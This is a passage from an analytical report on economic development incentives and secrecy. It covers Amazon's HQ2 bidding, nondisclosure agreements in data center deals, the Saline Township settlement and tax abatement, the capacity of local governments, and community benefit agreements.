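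Jensen, who studied the Texas school districts, blames the secrecy. The state legislature, the City Council, unions and housing groups had no part in preparing the bid, Jensen writes in Equitable Growth's *Economic development public policy lessons abound in New York’s Amazon HQ2 debacle*, so they had no stake in defending it. But Virginia also negotiated in secret, as Jensen acknowledges, and its deal survived. That deal cost less and put more into schools and transport that other people would use, and officials had gathered support from school districts and from both parties' candidates for governor. Secrecy probably made New York's problem worse by hiding the opposition from Amazon too. For once the firm did not know something important, that the governor and mayor could not deliver the cooperation it wanted.

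In December 2019 Amazon announced that it would lease space for 1,500 employees in Manhattan. State Senator Michael Gianaris, a leading opponent, took this as a sign that the company would have come without incentives. This is weak evidence, since 1,500 jobs are far fewer than 25,000.

Amazon opened the first phase of its Virginia headquarters in 2023 and paused the second the same year. The 11-acre site for the second phase was still empty in June 2026, when Amazon was discussing temporary uses for it (ARLnow, *Morning Notes for June 12, 2026*, 2026). About 8,500 people work at the headquarters, while the original projection was 10,000 by 2024 (Janney, *Amazon's HQ2 hiring stalled in 2025*, 2026). Amazon added no jobs in 2025 that qualified for state money, and it now rates its confidence of reaching 25,000 jobs by 2038 as "moderate", after always rating it "high" until 2025.

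This kind of overestimate can produce a winner's curse, but Virginia pays for each job only after Amazon has filled it. CoStar News reported that the first state payment, nearly $153 million, was due in September 2026. At $22,000 a job, that would cover about 7,000 jobs. Arlington's first payment was $81,745, because hotel tax revenue did not pass the agreed baseline until fiscal 2025. Residents also gained space for a public high school, which in August 2026 moved into more than 30,000 square feet that Amazon had donated at the campus (McCaffrey, 2026, *Arlington Community High School moves into permanent home at HQ2*). However, paying only for filled jobs does not reduce the risk of paying for jobs that would have come anyway.

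### How much did ignorance cost the bidders?

Jay Carney, then a senior vice president at Amazon, said that finding and attracting talent had become the "overriding" criterion during the search. Amazon had an obvious reason to say this after accepting billions in subsidies, but its choice of sites supports the claim. Montgomery County, only a few miles from Arlington, offered $8.5 billion. If that offer was for the whole project, half of the project would have brought in about $4.25 billion, yet Amazon took $573 million in Arlington. On those figures, Arlington was worth at least about $3.7 billion more to Amazon than Montgomery County was, before any subsidy. Virginia could have won without paying anything if Arlington's advantage was greater than $4.25 billion, but only Amazon knows whether it was.

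Amazon turned down the highest bidders, which shows that cash did not decide the location. The information gap could still have hurt the host, because a favored site that didn't know it was the favorite could have overpaid. Virginia's offer was modest by the standards of the contest, but it may still have been more than the state needed to offer.

The information gap explains much less about the other bids. Amazon had said openly that it preferred metropolitan areas of more than a million people, but smaller places bid anyway, hoping to attract its attention, according to CBS News' *How will Amazon use the data it got from cities*. In early 2018 Scott Galloway, a professor at New York University's business school, predicted that Amazon would choose the New York or Washington area. City officials could presumably have guessed the same.

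Jensen and Edmund Malesky, who wrote a book on the politics of incentives, think most of the politicians took part knowingly and were not fooled by Amazon. In The Conversation, they argue that politicians had a reason to bid because voters give credit for a generous bid even when it fails, as their survey experiments suggest. A large losing bid also costs the treasury nothing, so it is poor evidence of what a city would have paid.

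The secrecy of the bids fits this account, though it has another possible explanation. Chicago argued that publishing its bid could help a rival, and a county court agreed. This reason is sensible during a contest but no longer applies once there is a winner. Yet weeks after the contest ended, about two-thirds of the bids were still secret, and Austin's chamber of commerce said it never intended to release the details of its own. By then Amazon had read the bids and the rival cities had lost, so residents were the main people who still didn't know what their officials had offered.

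## Nondisclosure agreements and whom they keep uninformed

Data center developers usually ask for a nondisclosure agreement before announcing a project, so the agreement can hide the project itself as well as its cost to the government. By contrast, the finalists for Amazon's second headquarters signed theirs after the company had publicly announced its search.

### What an agreement says and who signs it

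The NDA that Beaver Dam's development corporation signed with Balloonist, Meta's shell company, referred only to a "project" and mentioned neither Meta nor a data center, according to Wisconsin Watch's *At least 4 Wisconsin communities signed secrecy deals for billion-dollar data centers*. It barred the corporation from disclosing even "the existence of the project", so a resident who asked whether a large company was looking at the commerce park could not have learned that the corporation was keeping anything secret.

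Almost anyone on the public side may sign a nondisclosure agreement. A nonprofit signed in Beaver Dam. The city of Kenosha, Wisconsin, signed with Microsoft, which used its own name. In Rapides Parish, Louisiana (a parish is equivalent to a county), the signers included at least five state senators.

Who signs a nondisclosure agreement affects who else stays uninformed. Garofalo (2025) points out in *How to Rein in Big Tech's Secret Data Center Deals* that elected officials who did not sign may not receive key details of a project they are expected to vote on. If every member of a board signs, they all know the details but cannot discuss them with residents.

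Nondisclosure agreements often cover the end user's name and the amount of power and water the site will need. Garofalo, of the American Economic Liberties Project, says companies often refuse to disclose how much water a data center will use because they regard the figure as proprietary. Officials who sign an agreement may therefore still not learn the water figure, which the host government needs.

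NDAs can last for years, though some are short. Applied Digital, a Dallas-based data center developer, told North Dakota legislators that its NDA there lasted about six weeks, while it worked out whether the project was viable, and that it lifted the agreement on entering the permitting stage (Beach, 2026, *North Dakota governor says data center transparency bill not needed*). The same company signed its first NDAs for the Rapides Parish project in December 2024, and the state did not announce that project until May 2026, so the company evidently doesn't need the same length of secrecy everywhere.

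A public records request can succeed despite an NDA. In Hermantown, Minnesota, an environmental group used the state's records law to obtain hundreds of pages about "Project Loon", some of them more than a year old, Route Fifty (2025) reported. But people have to suspect that a project exists before they can request records about it. In Texas, the company can also object to the release, which delays it even if the objection fails, according to ProMarket.

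### What secrecy costs rival hosts, landowners and residents

The same clause keeps several groups uninformed, and each loses something different.

NDAs can cost rival hosts money. In the two-county example, county A overpaid because it did not know that county B had stopped bidding, and an NDA may prevent B's officials from telling A. The Uptime Institute lists playing one location off against another among the advantages that NDAs and shell companies give developers.

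A host government may also want secrecy, so that rival hosts can't see its bid and beat it. This protection is weak unless the agreement also binds the firm. Otherwise, the firm can tell a rival about the bid whenever that would lead the rival to offer more.

Landowners ask for a lower price when they don't know who the buyer is. Bisnow's *Tech Giants Have Long Kept Data Center Deals Secret* reports that Neila Wilson, who manages data center engineering at Visa, told an industry conference that the price "goes up exponentially" when the seller knows. The secrecy saves the firm money at the seller's expense and costs the host government little, unless the government owns the land. The firm no longer needs secrecy for this purpose once it has bought the site.

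Residents lose the chance to object or ask for changes while the terms are still open, which affects whether they can be said to have consented. When Meta wrote on Facebook that it was honored to have joined Beaver Dam, the first reply came from a resident who "would have been honored to have the opportunity to decline this."

Keeping residents uninformed can also get the local government a worse deal. A board that has to face skeptical voters can credibly tell a firm that it cannot accept a poor offer, but it loses that argument if the voters don't know about the project.

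A host government could inform rival bidders without informing its residents, or the reverse. Two counties could tell each other privately whether they were still bidding, which would help them negotiate on price but leave their residents uninformed. Or a county could publish a project's size, power demand and water use while keeping its tax offer confidential until the vote. An NDA that covers the project's existence rules out both.

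### How common the agreements are

The most commonly cited figure comes from Virginia, where Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, and Viktor Newby found NDAs in 25 of 31 cases. Accounts differ on what the 31 were. They are data center projects in Bonds's interview with Michigan Public and in Wisconsin Watch, but local officials in Bisnow. The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Data Center Development Deals* counts localities with an existing, approved or proposed data center, and Garofalo counts communities, defined the same way.

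The survey probably counted localities, because AI Now cites Bonds and Newby's own article and both accounts explain which places belonged in the count. A county that signed one NDA may have negotiated other projects without one, so the survey suggests that secrecy is normal among Virginia localities that host data centers but doesn't show what share of projects it covers. Garofalo thinks the figure of 25 is probably too low, because records laws often block the release of NDAs.

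In Louisiana, reporters used records requests to find at least 54 NDAs that elected officials had signed since early 2024, when Governor Jeff Landry took office. The agreements covered many types of projects, not only data centers, and nobody knows how many deals officials made without an NDA.

Wisconsin Watch looked at seven large projects in Wisconsin, together worth more than $57 billion, and found NDAs in four: Beaver Dam, Menomonie, Kenosha and Janesville. Menomonie's council voted to count data centers as "warehousing" two months after the city signed its NDA with Balloonist. Janesville announced in July 2025 that developers had approached it about a data center, and it asked for proposals. It signed an NDA two months later, so residents knew about the project before the confidential talks began.

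Officials in the other three places said little even without an NDA. In DeForest, the village planner discussed with the developer, QTS, when to seek approvals, and acknowledged that doing so without disclosing any details would be difficult. At a meeting on November 18, 2025, the village president said board members had learned of the project only "in the last couple of weeks." An email from one board member shows that the developer had offered members individual meetings about ten weeks earlier. In Port Washington, which also told reporters that it had no NDA, residents have tried to recall the mayor over what they see as secrecy about a $15 billion project.

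### Two Louisiana parishes

Applied Digital is building a $3.6 billion campus near Boyce, a town of about 1,000 people in Rapides Parish. The campus will draw 300 megawatts in its first phase. The company's NDAs used the code names "Project Lightning" and "Project Pixel". It signed the early ones with members of Louisiana Economic Development, the state agency that recruits business. In January 2026 it signed others with every member of the state-created industrial development board that negotiated the deal. The parish assessor also signed one.

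The board approved the deal on April 23. Shannon McManus, a resident and former sheriff's deputy, told Michigan Public that people had heard rumors since late 2025, but that officials either didn't answer their questions or said the details were confidential. At the town hall in June, officials and company representatives said an outside environmental study had found a negligible impact, then acknowledged they would not release it. Withholding the study is hard to defend as commercial secrecy, because the company was relying on it to reassure residents, who had no way to check it.

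Ralph Hennessy, the board's executive director, said Applied Digital had required the NDAs. Wes Cummins, Applied Digital's chief executive, said the company generally leaves local officials to decide how to involve the public. Both statements can be true, but neither man took responsibility for telling residents.

West Feliciana Parish, which is hosting a $10 billion data center, did not sign a nondisclosure agreement. Kenny Havard, the parish president, thinks such agreements are useful only when a company shares proprietary information, and that land sales and tax incentives should be public because they affect citizens. The parish put its land appraisals and its water and power agreements on its website, where they can help residents as well as other parishes, which can see what West Feliciana gave and got before they negotiate with a developer.

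Comparing the two deals cannot show whether openness brings a better price, because they differ in size and much else. The published file also includes the signed contract, which residents could see only after the parish had agreed to it. Havard's decision did not bind the state agency, whose officials may have made their own promises. Still, the project went ahead, although Susan Bourgeois, who heads the agency, says its work "just doesn't happen" without NDAs.

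### The reasons for secrecy

Companies most often say that NDAs protect them from competitors. Tricia Braun of the Wisconsin Data Center Coalition said a company doesn't want rivals to know where it is going or how fast. Google has argued that NDAs protect facility designs, new technology and its wider infrastructure strategy.

Keeping information from rivals is a good reason to hide the design of a cooling system, but a weak one for hiding a tax abatement. It also becomes weaker as rivals learn the information in other ways. A news report named Meta as the likely company in Beaver Dam in April 2025, months before Meta confirmed it. Emma Greenman, who sponsored a Minnesota bill to limit NDAs, argues that existing law already protects trade secrets and that the bill would not change that law, according to Minnesota Women's Press' *How Policy Around Data Centers and NDAs Are Moving*.

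Cummins gave securities law as his company's main reason for using NDAs. Applied Digital's shares trade publicly, so news of a possible campus may be "material non-public information", which could move the share price and which insiders may not trade on. The company uses NDAs to warn local officials who might not know the rule.

The concern is real, but it doesn't require long secrecy, because the company can end the risk by announcing the project. Microsoft, which is also publicly traded, has decided to stop using NDAs with local governments. Openness may be easier for Microsoft, though, because a single campus matters far less to its share price than to that of a company like Applied Digital.

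Bourgeois also argues that NDAs make companies more willing to talk and to allow more people into the talks, and that the agency uses them "to be more forthcoming." This was partly true in Rapides, where the company brought in senators, the assessor and a whole board, but these officials couldn't tell the public what they knew.

Some deals suggest that companies will negotiate without NDAs. Port Washington and Mount Pleasant, which is hosting a $7 billion Microsoft complex, both told Wisconsin Watch that they had signed none. David Tolson, the chief executive of the developer DBT Data, said his company won support in a community that had rejected five earlier projects, whose developers would not reveal the end user and other details. DBT promised to share detailed plans before filing them. This is a developer's account of its own success, but it suggests that openness can help a developer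 win support.

Projects that a host lost by refusing an NDA are harder to identify, because a company that walks away has no reason to announce it. West Feliciana, Port Washington and Mount Pleasant show that NDAs are not always necessary, but a host may still lose a project by refusing one, particularly if the company has similar sites to choose from.

Another defense of the agreements, from Oracle vice president TJ Ciccone, is that nearly every data center eventually goes through a public process that exposes all the relevant information. That may be true where a project needs a rezoning and gets a contested hearing. But in Rapides, the board voted with little discussion, and the environmental study was still secret after the vote.

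### Texas firms that fought disclosure

Secrecy can also continue after a deal is signed, when the public might want to know whether the firm kept its promises. Nathan Jensen and Calvin Thrall studied this using the Texas Enterprise Fund, which gives cash grants to firms choosing between Texas and another state. The fund can claw back a grant if the firm doesn't create the promised jobs, and the state lists clawbacks on its website.

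In November 2017, Jensen and Thrall requested every application and contract. Texas notified the firms and gave them ten days to object, and 45 of 164 did (*Who's Afraid of Sunlight?*, 2019). Many said that disclosure would help competitors. Apple's law firm challenged almost everything in the company's application, including material that was already public.

Firms that had amended their contracts were 15 to 24 percentage points more likely to object. The state had not published these amendments, and most of them made the firm's promises easier to keep. Firms that had suffered clawbacks, which the researchers expected to be the most secretive, were somewhat less likely to object, though this difference was not reliable in every version of the analysis.

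In 2007 the bank Comerica received $3.5 million for moving its headquarters to Dallas and creating 200 jobs. An amendment five years later let the bank count jobs at two subsidiaries. It could also count 15 executives, including the chief executive, if they moved to Dallas or Houston. Lockheed Martin cut its target from 800 jobs to 550, and its grant fell by nearly the same proportion, from $5.48 million to $4 million. Ferris, a medical products manufacturer, cut its target by 20 percent and its grant by less than 7 percent. Comerica and Lockheed Martin objected to the records request.

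Jensen and Thrall suspect that firms care more about public embarrassment than about the money, since some accepted smaller grants in return for easier terms. Every firm could have used the argument about competitors, so it doesn't explain why firms whose terms had been quietly amended objected more often.

The researchers describe their evidence as suggestive. Their main analysis covers 125 projects, and they could not read all the amendments. The pattern does not appear in the first 63 contracts the state released, where 10 of the 29 firms with amended contracts had objected (34 percent), compared with 14 of the other 34 (41 percent). That batch may be unrepresentative because the state was releasing files in waves and an objection slows a release. Few of the firms were building data centers, but a data center host that negotiates a clawback faces the same risk if officials can privately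 weaken it.

### A rule that forced disclosure

If secrecy helps firms obtain generous terms, governments should become less generous when they have to publish the cost. The same two researchers tested this using an accounting rule called GASB 77. The Governmental Accounting Standards Board, which writes the accounting standards for American state and local governments, issued the rule in August 2015. It required governments to report how much tax revenue they had given up through abatements. Dozens of business groups, consultants and local governments had opposed it.

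*Does Transparency Improve Public Policy?* (Thrall and Jensen 2022) covers 747 cities with more than 50,000 people and the 2,750 incentive deals associated with them in 2015 and 2016. It compares tax incentives with other incentives, and cities in states that require them to follow the Governmental Accounting Standards Board's standards with cities in states that do not. Neither comparison showed that the board's rule requiring governments to disclose tax abatements changed spending on tax incentives.

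At least 22 percent of cities failed to report as the rule required in 2017, and at least 20 percent failed in 2018. These figures count only cities that had recently given tax incentives and then listed none. The researchers also suspected that elected officials might not know what their accountants were publishing.

The result is a reason not to expect disclosure alone to lower the price, but it is weak evidence about NDAs. The rule produces annual figures after the deals are done, so county A can't learn from them that county B has dropped out, and residents can't read them before a vote. The data also end 16 months after the board issued the rule, which left voters little time to react.

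### Microsoft's decision and the new bans

In March 2026 Microsoft announced that it would stop using NDAs with local governments where it builds data centers, saying it wanted to strengthen public trust. According to Bisnow, Microsoft also had a commercial motive, because secrecy had begun to cause projects to fail. In Boyd County, Kentucky, for example, residents spent much of a three-hour meeting discussing their discovery that officials had known about a proposed campus for months.

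Google, Amazon and Meta declined to make the same promise at an Ohio legislative hearing. Many developers also have NDAs with their tenants that stop them from naming the end user, even after they announce a project. A government that refuses to sign an NDA can therefore still be negotiating with a developer that isn't allowed to tell it who will use the data center.

In 2026, Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, banned NDAs on data center projects, but only for the agencies he oversees. A state senator's bill would extend the ban to local governments, and *Pa. Senate committee advances bill to prohibit NDAs in data center development* reported in October that the bill was headed for a Senate vote.

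Legislators in more than a dozen states have introduced bans on data center nondisclosure agreements (NDAs), against strong opposition from business groups. Only Delaware's had passed a legislature by August 21, 2026, according to *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success* (Miller, 2026). It passed the Senate 20–0 and the House 37–3, and the record in LegiScan's *DE SB312* (2026) shows no decision by the governor. The bill would prohibit state agencies, counties and municipalities from signing NDAs that keep the public from information about data centers of 100 megawatts or more, according to the summary in the Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill 312* (2026). Any such agreement would be "void and unenforceable", WBOC reported.

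New Jersey's Senate passed a broader bill on October 29, 2026. The bill would also ban NDAs between developers and people selling them land, and would block approvals for any applicant that broke the rule, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Senate passes bill to ban secrecy agreements in data center approvals* (2026). Banning NDAs with sellers would make it harder for developers to buy land cheaply by hiding their plans for it.

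In September, North Dakota's Senate voted 32 to 15 against a ban on nondisclosure agreements for data centers and industrial projects. One opponent, Senator Jerry Klein, said the bill's definitions were so broad that they could cover a hospital's IT room (Erickson, 2026, *Bill banning data center & industrial project NDAs falls*). Governor Kelly Armstrong told legislators that the state's records law already bars officials from signing such agreements, though he acknowledged debate about its enforcement. He also thought it made no sense to punish a company for an official's violation. Supporters replied that people who break the existing law face little consequence, and that the threat of losing a permit would change that.

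These bans would not have stopped all the secrecy in Wisconsin. Delaware's wording might not cover a nonprofit like the one that signed for Beaver Dam, and a ban on nondisclosure agreements would not have made DeForest's staff speak up earlier.

Some local rules go further. Big Rapids Township, Michigan, forbids its employees and elected officials from signing NDAs on matters of public interest or taxpayer funding. According to the AI Now Institute, Pima County, Arizona, still allows NDAs, but they expire 90 days before a public body votes, and the county must then disclose all the details. Under that rule, the Rapides board would have had to publish its deal by January 23, 2026, the same month its members signed their NDAs.

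## Staff, expertise and time on the public side

Under Pima County's rule, officials and residents get 90 days to read a deal before the vote. They still need the staff, expertise, money and time to judge whether its terms are good. A host government needs the same resources to estimate the cost of a tax abatement, check a forecast of water or power use, draft a clause that a court will enforce, or defend a refusal if the firm sues.

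Related Digital, the developer of the data center in Saline Township, Michigan, told residents that the project would bring Saline's schools $8 million a year. Oracle (2025), for which Related is building the center, promised the same sum for "area schools". Few people could have checked the figure. Tim Austin, the school board's treasurer, doubted it, and a reporter for The Saline Post asked David Arsen, an emeritus professor of education policy at Michigan State University, about it (*The Data Center in Saline Township Will Not Provide $8 Million*). Arsen explained that when a Michigan school district collects more local tax for its operating budget, the state reduces its aid by the same amount. The project would add to the statewide school fund and to a few separate local taxes, such as those that repay school bonds, but it would not help Saline pay its teachers.

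### What officials said about their own knowledge

In 2026 the Federation of American Scientists interviewed elected officials, economic development staff, water utility staff and others in states where data centers are growing quickly. Nearly every local government practitioner interviewed had wondered who else had dealt with a data center project. They mainly found out by informally calling people in the same job elsewhere, because there is no organized way to learn this.

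Even practitioners with years of data center experience had only learned in the past six months about community benefit agreements, binding contracts that list what a developer will give the community. Several interviewees knew of no data center that had ever closed, so the clauses that require a company to clean up its site appear to be untested.

Water utilities and environmental advocates complained most consistently that data centers don't report their water and power use in a standard form, so a utility can't check actual use against what the company promised when it got its permit. Hiring an engineer would not solve this, because the engineer would have no figures to check.

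The federation reports recurring themes but no counts, so the interviews are better evidence of what kinds of gaps exist than of how common they are.

### How Saline Township came to accept a data center

The proposal reached Saline Township in mid-2025. Fred Lucas, the township's attorney, told The Sun Times News that the township had not sought a data center or discussed one in advance. In July Related Digital applied for a conditional rezoning, in which the applicant limits the land to one use and accepts enforceable conditions. The planning commission rejected the application after a hearing, and the township board rejected it on September 10. The treasurer, Jennifer Zink, said the project conflicted with the township's master plan and that the fire department was not ready for it.

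Two days later, the developer and the landowners sued the township, accusing it of exclusionary zoning, which means unreasonably shutting out a legitimate use of land. Planet Detroit (2025) reported that the township was exposed to this claim because it had no industrial areas. The township then brought in David Landry, a lawyer who specializes in zoning litigation. Landry told residents that the plaintiffs had shown a need for the data center, and that a court could consider need in the surrounding area, perhaps all of Washtenaw County. To win, the township might therefore have had to argue about demand for data centers well beyond its borders.

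Officials' accounts suggest the township feared both the cost of the case and losing it. Its insurance for zoning litigation paid at most $500,000, including legal fees, which Lucas said could reach hundreds of thousands. Lawyers warned that the plaintiffs could add a claim for damages and mentioned a $50 million judgment against a community in northern Michigan. Lucas called such judgments rare, but one that size would equal about 77 years of the township's tax revenue, which Related's representative had put at about $650,000 a year.

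Lucas said that winning would not prevent a later data center on the same land, according to Planet Detroit (2025). Lucas also worried that the developer could partner with a public university. Local zoning doesn't apply to public universities, so the township could have ended up with a data center that it couldn't tax or control.

Less than three weeks after the suit, the Saline Township board met its lawyers in closed session for more than two hours, then voted in public to settle. Lucas told WEMU's *Saline Township approves consent agreement for rejected data center* (2025) that "this was not a choice between do we want it or not." Supervisor Jim Marion, who cast the only vote against settling, told Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developer Takes a Small Michigan Farming Community to Court* that if the township lost in court, "we'll cross that bridge when we come to it."

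The board changed Related's draft before approving it. Besides the $14 million in funds, the settlement includes a noise limit of 55 decibels, a ban on using water for cooling, a duty to replace neighbors' wells if they fail and a promise not to expand. Lucas argues that the township would have had none of these protections if it had lost in court. Tim Bruneau, a resident, thinks that the lawyers scared the board and that it should have asked for far more or refused to settle.

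The township also made a procedural mistake. On January 14, 2026, the board voted to rezone the land "as ordered by" the county court. Later that month it reversed the vote, and Landry explained that a court cannot order a municipality to zone in a particular way. The reversal made no difference to the developer, but it blocked a referendum residents wanted on the rezoning, according to ClickOnDetroit (2026).

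### The $147 million tax break

Michigan lets local governments halve the property tax on a new industrial facility for up to 12 years. A council can normally approve or deny the request and choose the number of years (Village of Millington, 2026). Saline Township gave up that choice in the settlement, which required it to approve the tax break (Michigan Public, 2026).

The settlement put the project's value at $4.8 billion, but by July 2026 Oracle valued it at $43 billion. At that value, the tax break would be worth an average of $147 million a year, or about $1.8 billion over 12 years. Gardner (2026) writes in *As data centers grow in Michigan, officials ask* that it appears to be the largest local tax abatement in the state's history. The abatement is in addition to the state's own exemptions.

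On July 14, after residents spoke against the project for nearly two hours, the board voted to grant the tax break on only $4.8 billion of the value. Bridge Michigan calculated that this cut the saving to less than $20 million a year. The board also added a clawback that applies if the company doesn't finish the project or operate it for the full 12 years. Related said the vote was inconsistent with the settlement.

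The smaller tax break lasted three days. On July 17 the board voted 5–0 to remove the cap but keep the clawback, after its attorney warned that the cap violated the settlement and could cost the township damages and legal fees, according to Planet Detroit (2026). Oracle therefore got everything it had asked for without having to threaten to build elsewhere.

Of the $147 million a year, $105 million would have gone to state and local education and $27 million to the county, leaving at most $15 million for the township and everyone else. The board would have taken on all the legal risk of keeping the cap for at most about a tenth of the benefit. This put Saline's board in a similar position to the Texas school districts, although it had tried to refuse.

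Even with the full tax break, though, the project should pay about $147 million a year in property tax, and Oracle told WXYZ that the township would receive roughly 2,000 times what farmland would have brought in.

A resident, Kathryn Haushalter, and an attorney, Ellis Boal, have since asked the State Tax Commission to reject the tax break. They say the township never held the public hearing required before creating an industrial development district, and that Oracle cannot apply without a valid district. The township had scheduled the hearing for the night the board refused the rezoning, but Lucas told members then that they no longer needed it. The board created the district anyway in October. Boal argues that a hearing now would come too late, because an applicant can't start construction more than six months before applying (Michigan Advance, *In bid to stop Saline Data Center tax break*,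 2026). A lawyer for the township said he had not seen their letter and could not comment. If the commission agrees with Boal, Oracle would lose the entire tax break, but the township might then face a claim that it had broken the settlement.

### What Saline Township was missing

The township had an engineer and legal advice, including from a specialist, but not enough money to risk losing in court. Zoning some land for industry years earlier would have weakened the exclusionary zoning claim and cost much less than a lawsuit. One official interviewed by the Federation of American Scientists advised others to decide whether, where and on what conditions they want data centers before a developer arrives. For Saline, that would have meant accepting some industry somewhere. Lucas now hopes the data center site will help protect the township against similar claims.

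The tax break is a clearer example of a capacity gap. A clause limiting it to the first $4.8 billion would have been worth about $130 million a year to schools, the county and others. The clause would have protected the public even if the board did not know that the project would grow to nine times its stated value. But the township's lawyers may have asked for such a clause and failed to get it, since Related had more bargaining power in those talks.

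### Officials who want the deal anyway

Better staff will only improve a deal if the officials in charge want better terms, and governors have an electoral reason to want the deal itself. Slattery (2021), in *The Political Economy of Subsidy Giving*, studied 122 governors who ran for re-election between 2002 and 2018 and compared counties that had won a subsidized firm with similar counties in the same state. The governor's vote share was 0.9 to 2.3 percentage points higher in the winning counties, depending on the comparison group. That effect is small compared with the average incumbent's 56 percent of the vote, but governors seem to respond to it. Those who could run again were willing to pay 20 percent more for an average manufacturing plant than those who had reached their term limit.

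Voters seem to reward the announcement more than the jobs. A deal early in a governor's term had less than a third of the effect of one in the election year, even though it had more time to produce jobs.

Slattery found little evidence that governors use subsidies in openly political ways, such as steering firms to particular counties. Governors who face re-election may simply work harder to attract firms. Slattery also thinks that politicians and voters both expect larger benefits than they get. Good analysts could correct that mistake, so some of the apparent lack of will may be a lack of capacity. But a governor who gains votes from announcing a deal has little reason to ask for a more careful forecast.

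These findings may not apply to data centers. Data centers promise far fewer permanent jobs than the firms Slattery studied, and only 14 percent of Americans support a data center in their community, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by Planet Detroit. State and local officials can also face different incentives over the same project. Governor Gretchen Whitmer announced the Saline data center in a press release that credited a law she had signed to lower the cost of such projects (The Saline Post, *Gov. Whitmer Announces Open AI, Oracle Behind Saline Township Data Center*). The township clerk, Kelly Marion, described months of angry calls and accusations that the board was taking bribes.

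Saline Township had the opposite problem from Slattery's governors. Its board voted against the project and later tried to shrink the tax break, but the township could not afford to defend either decision.

### Larger governments

A state government has far more staff than a township, and it can avoid negotiating each deal by setting the same conditions for every data center, as Michigan does with its exemption from sales and use taxes. The company must invest at least $250 million and create at least 30 jobs that pay 150 percent of the regional median wage, according to the Michigan Economic Development Corporation's *Enterprise Data Center Sales & Use Tax Exemption*. It must keep the jobs until the end of 2050, and the state checks the investment itself.

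Fixed conditions prevent a firm from taking advantage of a weak negotiator. But the state set them too low to matter for the largest projects, since a $43 billion campus has to create no more jobs than a $250 million one. The state also protected local governments by denying the exemption to a data center that receives a local property tax break, unless the local government approves by resolution. This did little for Saline Township, which had already agreed in the settlement to approve the tax break.

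Leaders of large local governments can also disagree about whether to offer incentives at all. In Wayne County, which includes Detroit, the county executive, Warren Evans, vetoed tax incentives for a Google data center in Van Buren Township, and the commissioners overrode the veto, according to CBS News' *Wayne County commissioners override Warren Evans' veto*. They disagreed even though the county presumably had the staff to analyze the deal.

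Large governments can misprice assets too. Chicago sold the rights to its parking for 75 years to a company that recovered its costs and made a profit in less than ten, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Because assets are hard to value decades ahead, the federation recommends that governments offer tax incentives only if they can reopen the terms after five years. This would reduce the need for a good forecast, but a project's value can change much sooner, as in Saline, where the official value rose ninefold in nine months.

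### Ways to give small hosts more capacity

Several hosts could share experts. Oklahoma does something similar for state programs. The Oklahoma Incentive Evaluation Commission (2026) has consultants review the state's incentives in turn, and its 2026 list includes a tax exemption for computer services and data processing, last reviewed in 2023. Regular reviews can help a legislature see that a program costs too much, but they would not help a town that must respond to a contract next month.

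Local governments could get advice more quickly from universities. The University of Michigan's Center for EmPowering Communities advises them on sites for wind and solar power, according to Taubman College's *Mills discusses data centers with Inside Climate News* (2025), and could plausibly do the same for data centers. But a university may have interests of its own. The University of Michigan wants to build a $1.25 billion research computing center in Ypsilanti Township, where officials oppose it, and Stephen Ross, who founded Related Digital's parent company, is a prominent donor to the university. A township negotiating with Related Digital might prefer an adviser without those ties, though neither fact shows that the center's advice would be biased.

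Model ordinances would spare each town from writing its own rules. Pennsylvania has proposed one that municipalities could adopt voluntarily. A shared model would help, since the Federation of American Scientists found no uniform definition of a data center in the 42 local measures it reviewed. Some define one by floor area and others by water or power use. But a town has to adopt the model before a developer applies, and an ordinance can't set the price of a particular project. The federation's interviewees said that towns need both an ordinance and a benefit agreement, because neither can fill gaps in the other.

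Developers could also pay for the host's advisers, as firms did in Texas through their application fees. This is probably the most practical option for a place with Saline Township's budget, provided the host chooses the adviser and the adviser gets paid whether or not the project goes ahead. But the Texas districts had good advice and still approved tax breaks at the state's expense. Some hosts are slow to seek advice. In Lenox Township, Michigan, where residents suspect that officials are planning for a data center and officials deny it, the board voted 3–2 to put off a recommendation to hire independent specialists.

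Delay can sometimes make up for a host's lack of expertise, because it is expensive for a firm in a hurry. In Minnesota, protests led a council to postpone its vote on a Google data center twice. Google then reduced the size of the project and dropped its request for an $80 million tax break, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google data center wins approval in Minnesota after protests delay council vote*. A moratorium is a more formal way to delay a project, but a host may need lawyers to defend it. CBS News' *Data center developer accuses Gibraltar city officials of unlawfully imposing 1-year moratorium* reports that a developer is suing the city of Gibraltar, Michigan, claiming that its one-year moratorium is unlawful.

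## What host governments obtain in signed agreements

Host governments seldom publish the contracts they sign with data center developers, so until recently hardly anyone could compare them. In 2026 the Federation of American Scientists made the first topic-by-topic comparison, covering ten agreements.

### How the federation found ten agreements

The Federation of American Scientists' *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements* (2026) describes a search that began with blog posts from Brookings and Columbia University, which led to Cedar Rapids, Iowa; St. Louis, Missouri; and El Paso, Texas. The researchers then searched local news for mentions of a contract and filed records requests for the contracts they could not find online. Only Lancaster, Pennsylvania, calls its contract a community benefit agreement. The others have names such as "development agreement" and serve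 the same purpose along with many others.

This method finds deals that somebody had already written about or that state law lets outsiders read. It misses hosts whose NDAs are still in force and hosts that signed nothing and collect their normal taxes. Two of the ten are not quite signed contracts. For Warrenton, Missouri, the federation worked from a cost-benefit analysis, and some of St. Louis's terms may still be under negotiation.

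The most common terms concern money. Nine of the ten agreements deal with taxes and eight with payments from the developer, while six mention water, six energy and five noise. The table lists the main terms of eight agreements, leaving out those in Pima County, Arizona, and DeKalb, Illinois. It uses the federation's figures except where local reporting or the contract gives better ones.

| Host | Local tax break | Developer's payments | Permanent jobs |
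|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar Rapids, Iowa | 70% of added property tax back for 20 years, per phase | Up to $18 million | At least 15 per phase |
| El Paso, Texas | 80% of city property tax back, per phase | About half the cost of rebuilding a road | 50 in all, or the rebate shrinks |
| Festus, Missouri | 100% of equipment tax, falling to 75%, over 25 years | $45 million | 150, an estimate |
| Frederick County, Maryland | None in the agreement | More than $110 million | No term |
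| Lancaster, Pennsylvania | None in the agreement | $20.25 million | 150, given as background |
| Marysville, Ohio | 100% of tax on each new building for 15 years | About $1.2 million a year | 50, an estimate |
| St. Louis, Missouri | None | Almost $16 million | 200, with damages for a shortfall |
| Warrenton, Missouri | 75% of most equipment tax for 15 to 20 years | About $79 million | 70, or the developer pays more |

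### The Cedar Rapids rebate

Under the federation's test, a developer should pay the community at least as much as the developer saves from a tax break. The test is easiest to apply in Cedar Rapids, because the city published both amounts.

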